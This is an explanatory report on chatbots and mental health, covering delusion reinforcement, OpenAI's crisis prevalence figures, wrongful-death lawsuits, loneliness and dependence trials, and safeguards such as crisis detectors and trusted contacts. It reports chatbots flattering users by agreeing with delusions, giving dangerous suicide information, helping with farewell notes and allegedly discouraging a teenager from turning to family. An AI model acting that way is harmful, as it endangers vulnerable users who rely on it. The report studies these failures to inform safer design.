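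The chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns, and the risk built up from message to message, although no conversation lasted more than ten turns. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a presentation of the study, adds that reducing one kind of risk can make another worse. For example, a chatbot that refuses to keep reassuring someone with OCD may be following good practice, but the same firmness could feel like rejection to someone with insecure attachment.

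Chatbots also have trouble with delusions that users only hint at. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which simulated users gradually expressed more delusional thoughts. The models were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only implied. A user who asks why the same car keeps passing their house is harder to recognise as delusional than one who says they are dead.

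OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports a test of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. By the company's automated scoring, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 27% with the previous version of the model to 92% with the updated one.

Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies in conversations of this kind. Experts agreed on how to rate a reply 71% to 77% of the time across the areas OpenAI tested, so a score above 90% partly reflects how well a model follows OpenAI's definition of a good answer.

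The post includes ChatGPT's reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges that the person is frightened, then states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It also suggests ways to calm down and mentions 988, the American crisis line. Unlike the models' replies in Moore and colleagues' test, it is sympathetic and also challenges the belief.

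There is less evidence about eating disorders. In the review by Diel and colleagues, one study of conversations between patients and a chatbot found a risk of harmful replies about eating, and another paper describes a chatbot that promoted harmful eating behaviour among teenagers. Anthropic reports that, without its website instructions, Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests slightly worse than Opus 5. Requests about disordered eating accounted for a small part of the difference.

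OpenAI says eating disorders were among the areas where GPT-6 Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol in tests for users under 18. It sets stricter limits on this subject for teenagers than for adults.

### Can a chatbot make someone delusional?

Newspapers have reported on people whose delusions appeared or grew worse while they talked to chatbots. Some of these people have gone to court. One California man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

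Several researchers have proposed that a user's belief and a model's agreement can strengthen each other. Diel and colleagues summarise one version, which its authors compare to *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people. It might work like this:

1. A man who has hardly slept suggests that his neighbour's lights are a signal to him.
2. The chatbot, whose training favours agreement, treats the idea as plausible and helps him look for a pattern.
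3. He takes this as confirmation from someone else, and returns with more examples and greater certainty.
4. The earlier exchange, and any notes saved from it, now influence the chatbot's next replies, so further agreement becomes more likely.

The belief can grow even though the chatbot has contributed no evidence. If a person updates a belief in proportion to the evidence, then

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

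Suppose the chatbot agrees 90% of the time whether or not the lights are a signal. The fraction is then 1, so its agreement should not change how sure the man is. But if he thinks the chatbot would agree with a false idea only 30% of the time, he will multiply his odds by three each time it agrees. If he starts out 2% sure and treats each reply as separate evidence, five agreements will make him 83% sure.

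Delusions don't follow such simple arithmetic, and people can hold them firmly with no outside support. But the calculation shows why it matters that some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described an agreeable chatbot as "objective".

Researchers disagree about what role chatbots play in psychosis. A chatbot might cause it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might trigger an episode in someone already vulnerable, perhaps by keeping them awake at night or replacing friends who would have noticed that something was wrong. Or heavy chatbot use might merely accompany an illness that had already begun. Diel and colleagues cite research showing that people in the early stages of psychosis often search the web for explanations of their strange experiences. Mania may also lead someone to write to a chatbot until dawn.

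The review found only seven papers on the subject. Six were theoretical, and the seventh tested models rather than patients, so none can settle the question. Diel and colleagues recommend studying the chat histories of people who became delusional. Dated messages could show whether a delusion appeared before or after heavy chatbot use began, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

Even if chatbots never cause psychosis, they could make an episode worse. A man who already believes that his neighbour is signalling to him may put off seeing a doctor if the chatbot treats the belief as plausible.

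### How many users show signs of a crisis?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's post of October 27, 2025. The last column of the table converts them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
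| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Diel and colleagues still relied on these estimates in August 2026 but noted that nobody outside the company had verified them.

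OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter such low figures. For example, if 700 of every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 80% of them would find 560 and miss 140. If it also wrongly flagged 0.05% of the other users, that would add about 500 people, and nearly half of all the users flagged would not have these signs.

The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. In any group of 800 million people, many will be suicidal in a given week, and some will say so to a chatbot if they use one. The estimates don't cover how ChatGPT replied to these users or what they did afterwards. They also cover only a single week, so they don't show how many people reach such a crisis in a year.

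### The lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had been confiding in ChatGPT for months. They allege that it gave him information about suicide, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help him write a farewell note.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November. It argued that Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' descriptions could be accurate, since in Moore and colleagues' test GPT-4o recommended a professional and gave the dangerous information in the same reply.

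Another death had raised these questions before *Raine v. OpenAI*. Moore and colleagues mention Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died in February 2024 after talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. But the Raine case concerned the general-purpose chatbot that most people use, and similar complaints followed.

In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes what appears to be the same case and says the mother blames the chatbot's design. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports the claim that ChatGPT did too little to prevent the death. This differs from claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide, and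 judging it depends on what a chatbot should be expected to do when someone is in danger.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight American states also sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that the states coordinated their cases and that many of the accusations resemble ones they had recently settled with Meta.

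These are still mostly allegations. In August 2026, Diel and colleagues described the claims in such lawsuits as unadjudicated, meaning no court had decided whether they were true. Each side's lawyers choose which messages to quote in their filings. Complete transcripts would show everything the chatbot wrote, but a court would still have to judge whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently.

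### How common is the harm, and how common is the help?

Alexander Diel and colleagues searched for research on every kind of mental harm from chatbots and included 119 papers. Diel also led the survey of patients at the German clinic.

| Subject | Papers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly tests of replies to invented users |
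| Emotional dependence | 36 | Mostly surveys that look for correlations |
| Weaker thinking after leaving tasks to a chatbot | 15 | Surveys, interviews, reviews and three experiments |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory and one test of models |

The review's list of 22 kinds of harm comes entirely from the 32 papers in the first row. The harms range from false information and flattery to the sudden shutdown of a service that someone depends on. Thirteen papers mention the security of private data, twelve mention false information, and twelve mention bias. These counts show how often researchers raise a problem, not how often it happens.

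Diel and colleagues write that it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users. A test may show that a model can give a dangerous reply, but users might ignore that reply. The only survey of ordinary users on this point suggested that few encounter harmful content. The reviewers left out research on benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies, and they warn against concluding that chatbots do more harm than good.

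Some people say a chatbot helped them through a crisis. Moore and colleagues, who oppose using chatbots as therapists, cite a survey of more than a thousand users of the companion chatbot Replika, some of whom said it had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. They also cite interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health, many of whom described benefits. In a third study, almost half of American chatbot users with a mental health condition had used one for support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received replies that were dismissive, wrong, offensive or otherwise harmful.

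These accounts are hard to weigh against the lawsuits, because surveys can't include people who died and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. A person who credits a chatbot with saving their life may be right, but the worst of the crisis might have passed anyway. Most patients at the German clinic who had tried a chatbot in a crisis were less positive.

Experts on a panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought chatbots were probably harming people, but that nobody could measure how much. They also noted that ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly when users disclose distress and direct them to reliable sources of help. One panellist saw this as a possible strength, provided the chatbot is used to connect the person with another human.

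## Does regular use make people lonelier or more dependent?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel better each time and still be lonelier at the end of the year. Researchers need different evidence to determine whether a conversation lifts mood, whether months of conversations change loneliness, and whether they replace friends or therapists.

Researchers can test whether a conversation lifts mood by asking people how they feel just before and just after it, and comparing them with people who did something else. Loneliness changes slowly, so testing the effect of regular use takes a randomised trial of several weeks or more, with a group that doesn't use the chatbot. To show that a chatbot replaces time with other people or visits to a therapist, researchers also need to record these and show that the chatbot caused any drop.

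### Does the relief last?

The evidence for short-term relief from loneliness is fairly good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. On most days they also felt less lonely than a comparison group.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether such relief accumulates with daily use. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks (UBC, *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, which ran on GPT-4o mini and could refer back to earlier conversations. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

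The loneliness figures in the table come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The last column shows how many students carried on in the week after the trial, when they were free to stop, according to what Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better*.

| Daily task | Fall in loneliness | Carried on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Texting another student | About 9% | 33% |
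| Chatting with Sam | About 2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | About 2% | 3% |

Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing a single sentence did, although students reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

When the researchers had a model rate the conversations for empathy, Sam's messages scored higher than the students' did. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel less alone. A fellow student can also invite someone to a game night, and about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details.

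The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students had also met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them a head start. Most participants weren't very lonely at the start, and with about 100 students per group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from Sam. The trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn thinks chatbots might help isolated people, such as some elderly adults, more than students surrounded by potential friends.

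A longer trial had a similar result. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot over the next four weeks.

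### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The largest trial of regular ChatGPT use comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on 981 adults who agreed to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three types of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant liked).

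| Outcome | Scale | What it covers | With more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling lonely or isolated | Higher |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | Contact with family and friends | Lower |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress when apart from the chatbot, feeling a need for it | Higher |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences | Higher |

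On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The study had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The best-known result, in the last column of the table, does not come from a randomised comparison. Everyone had the same target of five minutes a day, but participants chose how long to spend, and their average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. The researchers took account of how lonely people were at the start, but they couldn't account for everything that happened afterwards. A man whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and also be lonelier by the fourth, even if the conversations did him no harm. Testing the effect of heavy use would require randomly assigning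 some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

The results for voice are hard to interpret. Among people with similar daily use, those who used either the engaging or the neutral voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But people talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and typed for only 4.4, so six minutes was typical for the first group but high for the second. Comparing people with equal use therefore undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. The advantages of voice also faded at higher levels of use, where people with the neutral voice socialised less than those who typed.

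For the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

The trial began with 2,539 recruits, but more than 60% left or failed to meet the requirements, which included using the chatbot enough. The results may not apply to people who would quickly lose interest in it.

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary users. They used automated checks to look for signs of emotion in more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users they examined closely almost never showed such signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional content stayed level or declined for most users and increased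 for a minority.

All these users had tried voice mode, so they don't represent everyone who types to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues also didn't know what was happening in users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something like a bereavement had caused an increase.

### Do chatbots replace other people?

Following people for longer hasn't settled whether chatbot use makes people lonelier or loneliness makes them use chatbots more. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times in a year. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. People who felt more isolated also tended to increase their use. The effects were small, and the measure of isolation was a single question. On a broader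 measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured contact with people directly. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being.

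Their own figures make this doubtful. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of such time went with about 0.14 more well-being. The link that runs through personal contact is the product of the two:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is tiny, only a third the size of the link that remained after accounting for contact (−0.06), which was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured chatbot use, contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing their friends less.

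A new analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial provides stronger evidence of a shift away from people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared whether participants said they would choose to talk to AI, a person or both about personal issues before and after the month.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
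|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Here the researchers decided who had personal conversations, so the topic itself probably caused much of the difference. The group that chose its own topics, which is closest to everyday use, moved towards AI almost as much. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that the habit often starts when someone opens a chatbot for a practical task and ends up getting comfort.

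These are only stated preferences, and nobody recorded whether participants called their friends less. After a month of personal conversations with a chatbot, nearly three-quarters said they would still choose a person.

### What counts as dependence?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling unable to cope without it or letting it crowd out other people. A person can enjoy a chatbot, use it daily and miss it when it's down without being dependent in this sense. Questionnaires don't always capture this difference. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questions with young adults' own views of their dependence. Always needing a chatbot to be available was no more closely related to those views than being interested in using one every day.

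Fang and colleagues measured dependence with a scale adapted from one for emotional dependence on people. Participants averaged 1.45 after the first week, close to the minimum of 1, so an increase among heavy users doesn't mean that most of them became seriously dependent. OpenAI's low estimate of heightened attachment among its users also suggests that strong cases are uncommon, though the estimate depends on the company's own definition.

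*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also tested behaviour. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. At the end they could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100), so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But some people may say goodbye out of politeness, and feeling sad when a conversation ends is much milder than being unable to cope.

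People may also depend on a chatbot for judgement without feeling attached to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists signs of this in real conversations, such as a model giving confident moral verdicts instead of helping users work out what they value. The woman who quarrelled with Nina might feel no affection for the chatbot and still ask it to judge every message her sister sends.

### Which features encourage attachment?

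Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of a warm personality. They added a pattern of numbers to the Llama 3.1 model's internal calculations, which made it friendlier and more likely to talk about itself. Subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. They varied the strength to create five versions and randomly assigned people to them.

The warm versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the cold ones, and raised the wish for future AI companionship by about as much. The effect peaked at moderate warmth, since the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unaltered Llama to that peak.

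By contrast, the difference in enjoyment shrank over time. Participants found warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that trains its model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations).

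Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder at each parting, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants, but about a quarter of people would show it if both ratings drifted up or down at random. The comparison between groups is more informative. Warm versions of the chatbot raised the share of people with this pattern by roughly four percentage points.

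Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this mostly didn't make them more attached. A month may be too short to tell. Someone who switches chatbots after two years has to explain their personal history again, which is a reason to stay even without affection for the chatbot.

An engaging voice can keep people talking, as it did in the MIT trial, although longer conversations didn't consistently lead to more dependence. Unprompted messages from a chatbot could encourage dependence by starting conversations the user hadn't planned, perhaps on an evening when they would have phoned a friend. Replies that end with a question make it easy to write one more message. None of the trials described here varied unprompted messages or closing questions, and the effects of both may be mixed. A question like "What happened after that?" can help someone think, but it can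 also keep them up late.

### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Attachment is most visible when a company changes the product. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study of people who depended on the companion chatbot Replika and reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one user reminded an AI companion of the messages and poems it used to send and complained that "you don't do those things anymore".

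General-purpose chatbots can prompt milder versions of this distress when they change or when people are about to lose access to them. In Phang and colleagues' survey, both ordinary and heavy users of ChatGPT were sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

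People grieve when a good therapist retires, so grief over losing a model doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful. But a therapist can spend several sessions preparing a client and recommend a colleague, whereas a model may be gone the next time the user opens the app. Saved conversations may not bring back the old model's manner, because a new model can respond differently to the same history.

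### Can chatbots lead people back to others?

Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily displace other support. In the Mexican trial, women with the Mindsurf app were more likely to attend psychotherapy than those without it, though a chatbot that only keeps the conversation going may not have the same effect.

Chatbots may also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks AI mainly helped them work out how to begin.

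People's preferences can also shift back away from AI. In two of Shi and colleagues' other experiments, participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with AI or a stranger, then spent five minutes talking to whichever one the researchers assigned. The share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 46% among those who talked to a stranger, but barely changed among those who talked to AI (about 68% to 70%). Preferences shifted after talking to a stranger even though participants rated the stranger's support no higher than they had expected. The biggest change was in how judgemental they expected a stranger to be.

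## Which safeguards in the product, and which habits of the user, reduce the risk?

Several newer safety features are meant to bring a friend, a parent or a helpline into a user's conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have explained how their safeguards work but have published little about whether users end up safer. Most of the evidence is about what chatbots write to invented users.

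### Training the model to give better replies

OpenAI first writes guides to good and bad replies for each kind of sensitive conversation. Clinicians write ideal replies and rate the model's replies, and the company uses this material to train and test the model. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the October 2025 ChatGPT update. The table gives OpenAI's results for two kinds of difficult conversation.

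| Subject | Drop in undesirable replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Replies that met OpenAI's standards, previous and updated GPT-5, scored by software |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The clinicians compared the update with different older models than the software did, so the columns needn't match. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the figures how much the clinicians' examples contributed.

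The research group Transluce also found progress in an outside evaluation of 77 model versions from eight developers, published in August 2026. Software simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations, and other software scored the replies. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of these conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Recent models almost never encouraged suicide.

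Recent models still had trouble when a user presented the danger as a practical task. They would help with a story about suicide even when details suggested that the story was about the user, and in a few conversations they ended up helping with a farewell note.

A model may also recognise a crisis but do too little about it. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. The standard is strict, since one omission counts as a failure, but the missing step may be the one that would connect the person with human help.

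Google has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to distinguish gently between what a person feels and what is true. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes this training but gives no test results.

### Filtering replies and switching models

The filter in the British advice trial replaced the few harmful replies it detected before users saw them. Such a filter doesn't catch the omissions in *DistressBench*, because a kind reply with no question about whether the person is safe tonight contains nothing to block.

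OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. This could matter a good deal, since models in K-Bench varied widely in how well they explored a patient's risk. But the company has reported results only for the October 2025 update as a whole, so the effect of switching models alone is unknown. Switching also requires the system to detect that a conversation has become sensitive, and a sudden change of manner may upset someone attached to the old model.

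### Detecting a crisis

On claude.ai, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. If it finds any, a banner appears with sources of human help. Anthropic's description of this detector doesn't include error rates.

Some crises become apparent only when several signs are considered together. Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots missed such signs and kept giving general advice when they should have urgently referred teenagers to a professional.

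OpenAI has tried to keep ChatGPT from missing warning signs in earlier conversations by giving it safety summaries, which are short notes about those signs. If someone writes on Monday that they want to die and on Wednesday asks an ordinary-looking question about a medicine, the note lets the model connect the two. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

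In OpenAI's tests, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The post doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone who is not at risk. So far the system covers self-harm and harm to others, but not eating disorders or psychosis in general.

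Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Assume the detector flags 95% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
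|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of alerts that are right is

1,425 ÷ 11,410 ≈ 0.125

or about one in eight. The detector makes a mistake about only 1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the correct ones by seven to one.

Raising specificity to 99.9% while keeping the same sensitivity would reduce false alarms to about 1,000, and 59% of alerts would be right. The easiest way to raise specificity is to require stronger signs before flagging anyone, but this misses more people who only hint at what they are going through.

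### Helplines, trusted contacts and the police

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alert. If one alert in eight is correct, acting on every alert does more good than harm on average only when responding to a false alarm does less than a seventh as much harm as responding to a correct alert does good.

Showing a helpline easily passes this test, since most people who don't need it can ignore it. Claude's banner offers chat, phone numbers and local services from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Gemini shows a one-touch link to call, text or chat with a crisis line and keeps it visible for the rest of the conversation.

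Studies consistently show that crisis counselling reduces distress, according to an Anthropic help page answer written with the network's operator, ThroughLine. That supports helplines, but a banner helps only if people use it, and neither company's announcement includes how many do. More calls also require more people to answer them, and Google is giving helplines $30 million over three years.

Apart from the banners, Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the companies' own apps than when developers used them directly. In Anthropic's own test of Claude Fable 5.1, however, the instructions on claude.ai helped considerably. Transluce covered more models and problems, so the instructions may help some models in some situations without making apps safer in general.

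Alerting a friend is more intrusive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact in advance. That person has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in but no quotations from the chat.

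Human review reduces false alarms but also misses some people at risk. If reviewers judged 90% of cases correctly, whether or not the person was at risk, they would pass on about 2,280 of the 11,410 people flagged in the example, and 56% of those passed on would be at risk. The number of at-risk people missed would rise from 75 to about 218. Real reviewers may do worse on subtle cases, where even the K-Bench clinicians often disagreed.

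Checking alerts also takes a lot of work. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, the assumed detector would raise about 10 million alerts a week. If each took five minutes to check, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact team as small. That is possible only if few people have signed up or the detector flags a much smaller share of conversations than assumed.

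Trusted Contact's main weakness may be getting users to sign up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. She asked about it by voice, though it didn't work in voice mode, and ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for this kind of feature and wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that it would reach people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. There is no published evidence yet on whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts.

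Sending the police is a much bigger step. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it could be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent. If the assumed detector sent the police by itself, seven of every eight visits would be to someone not at risk. A visit could frighten that person, and others who heard about it might stop telling anyone they feel suicidal.

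A visit is easier to justify if a trained person has read the conversation and found signs of immediate danger, such as a plan for that night, and nobody else can reach the user in time. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota asks who makes such decisions and how. Anthropic has internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a risk is when users or third parties report a concern, but it has published few details.

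### Protecting younger users

Anthropic requires claude.ai users to be at least 18 and to confirm this when they sign up. Software flags users who later mention being younger, and the company closes their accounts if a review confirms this. A 15-year-old can get around these checks by lying at sign-up and never mentioning their age, so Anthropic has been developing a detector for less obvious signs. Such a detector will also wrongly flag some adults, who may have to prove their age.

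Google lets minors use Gemini but tries to stop it from acting like a companion. For younger users, it isn't supposed to claim to be human, simulate intimacy or express needs of its own. These limits target the behaviors most likely to encourage attachment, though Google has not reported how well they work.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. The company says engagement from families has been encouraging but gives no figures. In Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, experts argue that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted with such products.

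Parental alerts can't reach the parents of a teenager who uses an unlinked account or another chatbot. They may also make things worse if a parent is the cause of the teenager's distress. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) notes that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people in unsafe homes. If a teenager is afraid of a parent, the alert might need to go to a school counsellor or another relative instead.

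A chatbot can have good crisis features and still be unsuitable for teenagers. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. The organisation still recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, because it can't reliably tell whether to give information, listen or refer them to someone else.

### Design that keeps the user thinking

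Outside a crisis, the main risk is that someone accepts a one-sided answer. In August 2025, OpenAI began changing how ChatGPT handles questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT is meant to help the person think the decision through rather than give a verdict.

Asking questions first is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the gratitude experiment, questions led more people to report deeper thinking but didn't improve their mood. A chatbot can also be evasive by asking questions. If a woman says her boyfriend has threatened to kill her, the chatbot should tell her clearly that she may be in danger and help her plan how to stay safe.

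A second model can check whether a conversation has met its goal. The breakup chatbot overit used one to record whether it had found and challenged a core belief. A journaling app could run a similar check before offering a conclusion, perhaps confirming that the user has considered another explanation and named some evidence against their own. This would catch conversations that offered only sympathy. But whether such a check helps users is untested, and a tired user could type "maybe I'm wrong" just to move on.

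Time limits are simpler to build and less precise. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, but it has published no trial of whether they reduce use or distress. The American Psychological Association also recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that it doesn't seem to have a continuous relationship with the user. That could conflict with safety, since a warning sign in one conversation can still matter days later. Safety summaries are one attempt to keep such information without using it to personalize the chatbot.

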